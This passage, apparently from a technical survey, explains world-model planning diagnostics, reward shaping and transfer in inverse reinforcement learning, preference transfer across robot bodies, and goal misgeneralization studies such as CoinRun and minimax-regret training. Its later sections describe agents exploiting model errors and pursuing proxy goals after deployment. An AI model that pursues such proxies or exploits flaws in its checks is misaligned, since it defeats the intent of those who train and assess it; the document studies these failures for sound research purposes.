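Plan-Real Spearman ranks 64 random action sequences from one starting point both by the model's cost and by how far from the goal each sequence ends when run in the simulator. It then takes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings and averages it over 30 pairs of start and goal. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. CEM-stage Spearman repeats the comparison on the plans that the cross-entropy method considers at the start, middle and end of its search.

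Four versions of LeWorldModel, some with extra training objectives such as inferring the action from two successive latent states, succeeded at the block-pushing task between 49% and 93% of the time. The information that simple probes could read from their latent states was nearly identical. The original scored 0.28 on Plan-Real Spearman, and the most successful version scored 0.41. A version trained only to infer actions scored 0.42 but succeeded just 64% of the time, so the measure doesn't capture everything that matters for control.

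The second diagnostic exposed a weakness that all versions shared. For the most successful one, the correlation was 0.54 among the first random plans, 0.25 halfway through the search and −0.01 among the final 30. The cost could separate good plans from bad ones but couldn't rank the finalists. An error bound from the same paper helps to explain this:

μ · c − ε ≤ latent distance ≤ L · c + ε

Here c is the real distance from the goal at the end of the plan, ε is the largest prediction error, and μ and L are the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder stretches real distances. Take μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5. A plan that ends 1 unit from the goal has a latent distance between 0.5 and 2.5. A plan that ends 4 units away has one between 3.5 and 8.5, so the first plan always ranks ahead of it. A plan that ends 2 units away has one between 1.5 and 4.5, which overlaps the first plan's range,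 so the two may be ranked in the wrong order. As the search narrows, the remaining plans have similar outcomes and their ranges overlap.

The large differences in success came after only one pass through the training data. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7% success, compared with 96% for the published LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues did one training run for each version, and their diagnostics require running every plan in a simulator.

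### New goals from familiar parts

A perfect cost function doesn't help if the model predicts the effects of actions wrongly. Suppose the robot drives right in every recorded episode in the corridor. A model that always predicts a move of one cell to the right, whatever the action, makes no errors in training. If somebody gives the robot the goal of reaching cell 1, to its left, the model predicts that driving left will move it right.

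*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with eight new tasks in four familiar environments. Each individual position and action falls within the range of the training data, but their combinations are rare there. In the block-pushing recordings, for example, the agent heads for the block and pushes it, whereas in one new task it must travel to a corner without touching the block.

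The researchers trained five types of world model on the original tasks only, and all five had trouble with the new combinations. To separate vision errors from prediction errors, they also trained predictors that received the true positions instead of images. These predictors planned as well as on the original tasks, or better, when the new task involved only movement through free space. They did worse on every task that required handling an object, where their prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times as large. Models that worked from images could fail in free space too. On a new route through TwoRoom, they predicted more accurately than on the original task but planned worse, which fits the problem with latent distance.

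Nam and colleagues then held the state fixed, swapped the action and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the recorded agent had nearly always acted the same way, such as on the approach to the block. A small change doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but it is what we would expect if the model had partly learned the recorded agent's habits instead of the effects of its actions. The goals an agent can plan for therefore depend on what the recorded agent was trying to do, as well as on where it went.

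### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a model wrongly predicts a passage through a wall, and one random plan in 100 uses that passage. A planner that compares 300 random plans has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and it will choose such a plan if the passage looks like a shortcut. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. The paper proves that, when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model has such a pair unless it ranks all policies correctly anyway or gives them all the same value. The proof doesn't show that the planner will choose the worse policy or lose much by it, so the paper also limits the size of the reversals. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model can't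 reverse two policies that differ by more than ε in both the model and the environment, provided that

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

where γ is the discount factor and δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities for any state and action. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the limit on reversals is about 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible total reward. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks ten times further ahead and the limit rises to about 10, or 10% of the highest total. However, a single impossible passage that the model predicts with certainty makes δ equal to 1, however accurate the rest of the model is. The guarantee then covers little more than one step.

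A common defence is to keep the planner away from states where the model is uncertain, which also rules out goals there. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to repair the model instead. A person looks at two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the model so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

matches the answers, where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a transition. The question has to be about realism, because somebody who judges success might prefer the robot that cuts through the wall.

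Each label carries little information, so a model learned from scratch needed about a million labels to match the accuracy of one learned from 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and selects mostly questions about states where several copies of the model disagree. With 100,000 labels on a small sliding-tile puzzle, it ended with half the error of a method that selected questions uniformly. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, uniform selection made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

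The budget for repairing flawed maze models was only 1,600 labels. In 10-by-10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while uniform questions raised it to 93.2%. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW reached 94.9% and uniform questions reached 93.2%. Uniform questions did better in one setting of two continuous control tasks, where disagreement was a less reliable sign of error.

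These results do not yet show that the repair method would work in practice. All the labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, and people would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured only prediction errors and did not run a planner on the repaired models. At 97.2% accuracy, about one transition in 36 is still wrong, and a planner could exploit those errors. Asking where the copies disagree also fails when they share a mistake, as the five predictors did in Kwon and colleagues' driving simulator.

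### A checking procedure

A builder can look for these faults before relying on a planner:

1. Take pairs of recorded states a known number of steps apart, including pairs on opposite sides of obstacles, and plot the planner's cost against the steps. If the curve flattens, replace the cost or give the planner targets within the range where it still rises.
2. Repeat the plot with imagined states in place of the encoded starting states. If a learned cost gets much worse, train it on imagined states too, and compare it with a simple linear one.
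3. Run a few dozen random plans from several starting points, in a simulator or where failure does no harm. Compare the cost's ranking with the real outcomes, then do the same for the planner's final candidates.
4. List the combinations of state and action that a new goal requires and the recordings rarely contain. Hold each state fixed, vary the action and check the predictions against what really happens.
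5. Carry out the plans with the best predicted scores and note where the real outcome falls short, since random plans may never touch the errors that a search finds. Correct the model there with new data or comparisons, and return to step 2, because a changed predictor also changes the imagined states that the cost has to score.

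## Moving a preference to new dynamics or a new body

Correcting an agent's world model doesn't necessarily correct its preference. Suppose engineers rewire the corridor robot so that its commands have different effects, and the robot relearns the dynamics perfectly. It may still head for the wrong cell, because its preference can contain traces of the old dynamics.

Most of the mathematics on this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. A reward should be more useful than a copy of the expert's actions, since the learner can use it to work out new actions when the dynamics change. However, several rewards can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

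### Potential-based shaping

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping uses it to add a bonus to the reward r for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives a state's potential on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Over a long run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved that any other added bonus may change the best behaviour, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

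Suppose the corridor robot earns 1 for each step it begins in cell 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 times the cell number. Pressing "right" in cell 1 leads to cell 2, so its bonus is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. A learner that stores one reward for each combination of cell and action could end up with this table:

| Cell | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −1 |
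| 2 | 7 | −11 |
| 3 | 6 | −12 |
| 4 | 5 | −13 |
| 5 (charger) | −4 | −13 |

From cell 1, driving to the charger and staying there is worth 6.6 under the true reward and −3.4 under the table. Staying in cell 1 is worth 0 under the true reward and −10 under the table. Every plan from cell 1 is worth exactly 10 less under the table, so the best behaviour is the same under both rewards, and an observer can't tell from an expert's behaviour which of the two the expert has.

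If the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped, pressing "right" in cell 1 pushes the robot against the wall, but the table still gives a reward of 8. The robot therefore stays there and keeps pressing "right", for a discounted total of 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80. Even a robot that starts on the charger drives away, because pressing "right" all the way to cell 1 is worth 63, while staying on the charger gives −13 a step. With the true reward, the same planner would press "left" and reach the charger.

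The table fails because it records the bonus for the cell where "right" used to lead. If the learner computed the bonus from the cell where the robot ends up, the robot would receive a penalty of 1 for each step it stayed in cell 1, and it would drive to the charger.

### Disentangled rewards

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the term "disentangled" for rewards that avoid this failure. A learned reward is disentangled with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The table above is disentangled if the set contains only the original corridor, but not if it also contains the corridor with swapped controls.

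Their main theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the current state, and that the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour in training. If the training dynamics also satisfy a condition called decomposability, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and is therefore disentangled for all dynamics.

To reproduce the expert's behaviour here, the learned reward must capture both which action is best and how much better each action is than the alternatives. Fu and colleagues therefore model an expert who usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, so that the frequency of each action indicates its relative value.

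Decomposability requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The corridor meets this condition because cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3, and so on, until the links connect all five cells.

If the robot bounced off the end walls instead of staying in place, it would always alternate between odd and even cells, and the two groups would not be linked. A learner could then add a reward of 2 for every even cell without changing the best behaviour, because all plans from the same starting cell would collect the same extra reward. But a new robot that could stand still would stay in cell 4 to collect 2 per step and never charge.

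Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly idealised and propose a different test. Let P be the matrix of the expert's probabilities of moving between states, and I the identity matrix. The test is whether the rank of P − I, its number of independent rows, is one less than the number of states. They show that large random matrices nearly always pass. The corridor with bouncing walls also passes, because the expert settles into a single loop between cells 4 and 5. But the extra reward for even cells still ruins the transfer there, so the test can't replace decomposability.

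They blame unstable training for much of the poor transfer that other researchers have reported. Independently of the test, they recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data, then training in the new environment with one that reuses old data.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their proof uses a three-state example with swapped actions, much like the corridor, and it works for rewards stored per state and action. However, it does not account for shaping computed from the actual next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that such shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

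Learning an arbitrary reward over next states is still unsafe. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward can fit the training behaviour perfectly and still take any values wherever an action's outcome has changed. In the original corridor, for example, "right" in cell 3 never led to cell 2, so the learner could assign any reward to that transition. After the swap, all ten combinations of cell and action have new outcomes, and the old demonstrations constrain none of their rewards.

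Even shaping computed from the actual next state can fail if the discount factor changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if a data source leaves potential shaping undetermined, a reward learned from it is not guaranteed to transfer to a new discount factor. Suppose the robot is in the original corridor and an engineer raises its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 so that it plans further ahead, but the learned bonuses still use 0.9. From cell 1, going to the charger and staying there is now worth −359, while staying in cell 1 is worth −100, so the robot stays in cell 1 even though the corridor and the controls have not changed.

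### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues built an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, that tries to separate the reward from the shaping. A classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. The classifier has to use the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

so that g can hold the reward and h can absorb the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state, then with perfect training g becomes the true reward plus a constant. In that case h becomes the value function, the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each state, again plus a constant.

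Without this structure, the algorithm learns the advantage, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. In the corridor, "right" has an advantage of 0 in every cell and "left" has a negative advantage. A robot that maximises the advantage after the swap therefore keeps pressing "right", as if it had memorised the expert's actions.

In random environments with 16 states, the version with state-only rewards recovered the true reward. After the researchers changed the dynamics, its policy was optimal, while the version with rewards for states and actions did only slightly better than random behaviour.

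Two further tests used simulated continuous movement. In a maze, the agent learned from an expert that went around the left side of a wall. The agent then had to go around the right side. Only the algorithm with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently, while the others tried to follow the expert's blocked path. In the other test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards before the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, compared with −58.8 for an ant that used a policy copied from the expert.

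An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was far from a full substitute. These 2017 experiments used tasks that are simple by current standards, but they show that an agent can learn a different way of moving from a state-only reward when the old way no longer works.

### Learning from two environments

Sometimes the true reward depends on the action, for example because some movements use more energy, and then the builder can't insist on a state-only reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly the two ways in which demonstrations from one environment leave the reward ambiguous: potential shaping, and changes to the reward for states and actions the expert never visits.

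Demonstrations from another environment can resolve the ambiguity that shaping leaves in the reward. In the corridor with swapped controls, an expert in cell 1 usually presses "left", whereas the table predicts "right", so the learner can rule the table out. If the learner knew exactly how often the experts choose each action in both corridors, it could determine the reward up to a constant.

In practice the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations, and two environments may be too similar to help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, in which the expert wants to be in state 1. In both training environments, actions barely affect what happens next, so the expert behaves almost the same as someone who wants to avoid state 1. The learner may therefore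 recover the opposite of the true reward. An agent using that reward would then avoid state 1 in a new environment where actions do matter.

They measure the difference between environments with principal angles. The possible shaping bonuses for one environment form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. The spaces for two environments always share one direction, adding the same constant to every reward, so their smallest principal angle is 0. The next smallest, θ₂, measures how close the spaces come to sharing another direction. When θ₂ is small, some change to the reward is nearly invisible in both environments but may matter in a third.

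Suppose the learned reward makes both experts look nearly optimal, with a shortfall of at most ε̂. The policy it produces under any other dynamics then falls short of the best possible by at most

ε = ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ₂/2))

where c depends on the task and on how randomly the experts act. At an angle of 10°, this limit is about 66 times as high as at 90°. The result requires experts who choose every action with some probability and visit every state. The limit can also be very loose, because c may be tiny when agents plan far ahead or experts are nearly deterministic.

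In a test on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one where each command had the effect of a different command.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a weaker result for a single expert. The learned reward transfers approximately to environments close to the expert's, meaning that even the largest principal angle is small. This is useful for a worn wheel or a slightly heavier load, but not for swapped controls.

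*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a builder has one set of demonstrations and data from the new environment. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the reward carry over into the plan. The paper's method solves for both at once, which cancels the main effect of one type of error, and it did better than the usual approach in a sepsis simulator. The builder still has to choose the average reward in each state under some reference policy, because the demonstrations can't determine it, and the combined method doesn't correct a wrong choice.

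### Choosing which dynamics to learn from

Collecting a demonstration is often harder than changing the environment. A robotics lab, for example, can easily alter an object's friction or weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues proposed a method that chooses the dynamics for each demonstration (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

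The method begins with a warm-up that cycles through the available environments. Then it estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It collects an expert demonstration there, updates the reward and repeats. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it only has to learn the weights.

After a long enough warm-up, the largest shortfall in any of the available environments is, with high probability, at most roughly proportional to

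d⋆ · d / N

Here N is the total number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent directions in the reward that the environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the limit, and adding redundant environments lengthens only the warm-up. For an environment outside the set, the limit has an extra term for parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, so the builder has to add a more informative environment.

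Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Without the warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up with the version without the warm-up after about 60 demonstrations. The largest reduction in demonstrations came from the version the guarantee doesn't cover, and Villin and colleagues consider their warm-up too cautious.

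The method often chose mazes with unreachable goals. When such a maze is open, the expert moves at random, and the learner can infer that all the reachable cells are equally good. A builder who keeps only successful demonstrations would lose this information.

In another test, the environments had 20 states and differed from each other to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the largest shortfall on 1,000 new environments:

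| Method | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.126 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the environments | 0.196 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 0.200 |
| Learning the reward in one environment | 0.244 |

Learning a reward in one environment worked less well than copying the expert in that environment, so inferring a reward isn't enough to make behaviour transfer. Choosing between training environments didn't help when they all revealed the same information. The evidence so far comes from small environments with simulated experts, and the method has to compute an optimal policy for each environment it learns from.

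### What carries over to an agent's own preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, a true reward exists, but the learner sees only behaviour. An agent that forms its own preference may receive the reward directly, or it may have no true reward to recover.

PlaNet receives a reward at every step. If its reward model predicts those rewards accurately, it can't add a shaping bonus in situations it has experienced, though it still could in states it hasn't visited. The model's scores depend only on the latent state, but that state can retain a record of recent actions. The model may therefore learn to score "just pressed right in cell 4" instead of "in cell 5". A builder can check for this by reaching the same cell through different actions and comparing the scores.

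The critic in DreamerV3 reflects more of the old dynamics because it learns to predict total future reward, which depends on where actions lead. In the original corridor, an accurate critic gives cells 1 to 5 the values 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10. These values depend only on the state, and a robot that received them as rewards would still drive to the charger and stay there.

Now suppose the floor under the charger tilts, so that the robot rolls back to cell 1 after each step of charging. With the true reward, it would keep returning to charge. If its reward were the critic's old values instead, it would never charge again, because shuttling between cells 3 and 4 would be worth 85.7 from cell 4, and repeated trips to the charger 82.9. The old critic meets the theorem's requirement that it depend only on the state, but not the requirement that it match how much better each action is than the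 others. After a change in dynamics, a builder should keep the reward predictor and retrain the critic and the actor.

An agent like Pepper, which learns its preference by counting visits, has no true reward, so "disentangled" is undefined for it until the builder specifies what the preference should achieve. Its planner can pursue the preferred states under new dynamics, but the old dynamics helped determine which states it visited often enough to prefer. Learning from several environments is still useful, because a builder could let copies of the agent form preferences under different dynamics and compare the results. If only the copies with a sticky wheel prefer cell 1, the wheel is probably the reason.

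### Transfer between robot bodies

All these theorems assume that the states and actions stay the same, but a new body can change both. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes the move to a new robot as a change of context in which the objective may stay fixed while the body's shape, sensors, dynamics or controls change. The old and new robots may then need entirely different strategies for the same task.

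*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for transferring preferences to new tasks and bodies. People first compare short recordings of robots doing several source tasks, choosing the better one in each pair. The researchers collected only 100 of these comparisons per source task.

An input adapter for each task converts the robot's states and actions into a common format. Shared layers then summarise each recording, and a reward model learns to score the summaries to match people's choices. Another network compresses the difference between the two recordings in a pair into a short code. Training makes this code preserve which recording people preferred, and gives the codes from different tasks similar distributions.

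Nobody labels recordings of the new task. While the new robot practises, the method compares the codes for pairs of its recordings with the codes from the source tasks. It matches new pairs with source pairs that have similar relationships to the other pairs in their own set, then copies the human choices from the source pairs to the new ones. The reward model continues to train on the copied labels, giving less weight to uncertain matches and to pairs unlike anything in the source data.

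Wang and colleagues tested transfer between bodies by moving preferences in both directions between Meta-World and Robosuite, two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. Performance was 5 to 15 percentage points lower than for transfer within one set. An earlier method, PEARL, matches recordings by their raw states and actions, and the accuracy of its copied labels collapsed when the body changed.

PrefO2O did best when it could match behaviour instead of joint movements. In tests within one type of body, removing the learned codes and summaries lowered performance most consistently. Several source tasks generally worked better than one, and a single source task worked better if it resembled the new task. The safeguards against unfamiliar pairs helped most when the source tasks contained few examples of the decisive behaviour, such as placing one cube precisely on another.

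People's choices favoured codes that corresponded to getting closer to the object, taking a direct path and, less strongly, moving smoothly. These qualities make sense for almost any arm, which probably explains much of the transfer. They are also rather general, and a robot couldn't work out from a preference for direct paths which object a person wants it to leave alone.

PrefO2O's reward model scores both states and actions, so the theorems on state-only rewards don't apply to it. PrefO2O starts with a new adapter if the new robot's states and actions have different dimensions from the source tasks', but it may reuse an old adapter if the dimensions match. The reward model could therefore start with the old meanings of "left" and "right" for a robot whose controls are swapped, and further training would have to correct them.

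The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Kinova arm. The arm stacked cubes in 7 out of 10 trials and put an object in a container in 6 out of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. These results are encouraging for moving from simulation to hardware, but the arm used finished policies and didn't learn a preference through its own body. Such hardware results are rare. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) found that nearly all tests of networks designed for many body shapes were run in simulation.

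Wang and colleagues expect PrefO2O to work only between related tasks. They consider it an open problem to transfer preferences that depend on a kind of behaviour that no source task includes. If all the source robots were bolted to a table, for instance, people's choices would contain no information about keeping balance. A walking robot given the resulting preference for direct paths might lean too far towards an object and fall.

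## Finding out which goal a trained agent has

An assessor often receives a robot that somebody else has trained. The assessor can watch it do its usual job, but has to predict what it will pursue somewhere else. Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 3 and always drives to the charger in cell 5. At least three goals fit this behaviour. The table gives the cell where a competent robot would stop under each goal, first in the familiar corridor and then in two altered ones:

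| Goal | Charger in cell 5 | Charger in cell 1 | Charger in cell 1, two cells added on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the fifth cell from the left | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Moving the charger separates the first goal from the other two, and lengthening the corridor separates those two from each other.

The same ambiguity can arise in any environment where two objectives have the same best policies throughout training and very different ones elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training method could produce any capable agent that does well on the intended objective, it could produce one that competently pursues the other objective in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

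### The first experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. If the agent had got stuck halfway, that would have been a failure of capability rather than a misgeneralized goal.

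Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was also enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Other agents learned to follow different features. One had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another trained with scarce keys and earned rewards for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests.

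In CoinRun, the critic and the actor also learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic assigned high value to a location, while the actor learned to move right. Someone who examines only the critic of an agent like DreamerV3 could therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training allows this failure. They describe an environment as a collection of levels, each with its own layout, and compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as "go to the right-hand end". In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy earns a return on the true goal more than C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels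 make up a proportion α of the levels in training and a larger proportion β after deployment.

Suppose the corridor robot earns 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise, and the charger is in cell 1 in 1% of training levels. A policy of always going right earns 0.99 on average, and the best policy earns 1. If training accepts any policy within ε = 0.02 of the best average, it accepts this one. If the charger is in cell 1 in 90% of levels after deployment, the robot's average falls to 0.1.

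Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this kind of average over a fixed mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls short of the true goal by more than βC. Whether training finds that policy or a better one depends on which is easier to learn.

### Training on the worst levels

Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses there:

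G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the true goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels that makes the regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy with the smallest such maximum. Researchers call this minimax regret training.

The adversary would respond to the robot that always goes right by choosing only levels with the charger in cell 1. The robot's regret in those levels is 1, so it can no longer pass training. If the agent can see the layout, one policy can be best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum averages at most 0.02 regret in any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. When the agent can't see everything it needs, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

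An adversary that minimised return instead of maximising regret could choose levels where a wall makes the charger unreachable. Every policy earns 0 in those levels, so the robot would learn nothing about which goal to pursue. Regret there is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them.

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy beforehand, but the guarantee assumes that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that these levels could come from a simulator or a world model. However, a world model trained only on data with the charger in cell 5 may not be able to generate a distinguishing level.

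### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods. Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed mixture, which amounts to maximising the average. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes random changes to the stored levels.

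The researchers varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Domain randomization needed quite a lot of them:

| Grid world | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
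| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. An assessor shouldn't assume that an agent learned the intended goal just because its training included some exceptions.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some methods did so with fewer. The methods used distinguishing levels much more often than those levels appeared in the fixed mixture. PLR⊥ can only store a level after drawing it, and the main version of ACCEL never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so both had trouble when distinguishing levels were very rare. In a separate test, an ACCEL variant that could create such levels prevented agents from learning the wrong goal even when the original mixture had none.

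Estimating regret was also difficult. The practical estimator subtracts the agent's current return from the highest return it has achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely did well in a distinguishing level by chance, so this estimator missed much of the regret, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. With an estimator that calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every proportion above zero. That calculation is feasible in a small maze, but for a household robot it would require already knowing a great deal about how to solve the robot's tasks.

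### Preferences shaped by earlier training

An agent's last training task may not be enough to predict what it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve were trained on one goal object, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

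They gave each object a score s and tested whether the scores could predict an agent's choices:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, even though they had never had to choose between the objects in most of these pairs during training.

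Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. An assessor should therefore test which features matter to a particular agent instead of assuming that the same kind always matters most. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. These were small networks in simple mazes, but the results are a good reason to ask for an agent's full training history.

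### A world model implied by competence

If an agent has a separate reward model, as PlaNet does, an assessor can check how that model scores particular states. Many agents have no visible world model or reward model, only a network that turns observations and instructions into actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is competent at a rich enough set of goals, its policy still contains a model of the environment's dynamics.

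The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best policy's chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two alternatives. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels grip on 70% of pushes. An assessor tells it to try to move right from cell 3 ten times, returning to cell 3 in between. With its first action, the robot has to commit to either at most k pushes succeeding or more than k succeeding. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is between 0 and 6 and "at most k" when it is between 7 and 10. In a version of the method from *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the assessor counts the seven "more than k" answers,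 subtracts a half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the estimate would be 0.695. The assessor needs only the robot's first action for each k and doesn't have to record how often the wheels grip.

Richens and colleagues limit the error of their own estimate to

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit for n = 101 is still about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all.

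The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a corridor with an inescapable hole. The agent must also always choose the same action in the same circumstances, and its goals must extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at next-step goals even if its policy contains no information about the dynamics. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi gives the example of a thermostat, which controls the temperature by comparing one reading with a set point.

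In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the dynamics with a low average error, because the agents did well on average.

### Competence doesn't reveal preference

The recovered model describes what actions do, not which results the agent wants. Richens and colleagues recover the dynamics from the policy and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the goal, but needs the policy and the dynamics. In the theorem, the assessor knows the goal because the assessor sets it. If the corridor robot reaches any cell on request, the assessor can work out how well the robot knows the corridor, but not what it would do without a request.

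An assessor who knows only an agent's policy can badly misjudge its goal. A robot that always presses "right" may want to reach the right-hand end and understand its controls, or it may want to reach the left-hand end and believe that the controls are swapped. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related result, that a model recovered from an agent's policy may make the behaviour look sensible and still be wrong about the dynamics, unless the agent's competence has been checked in the real environment.

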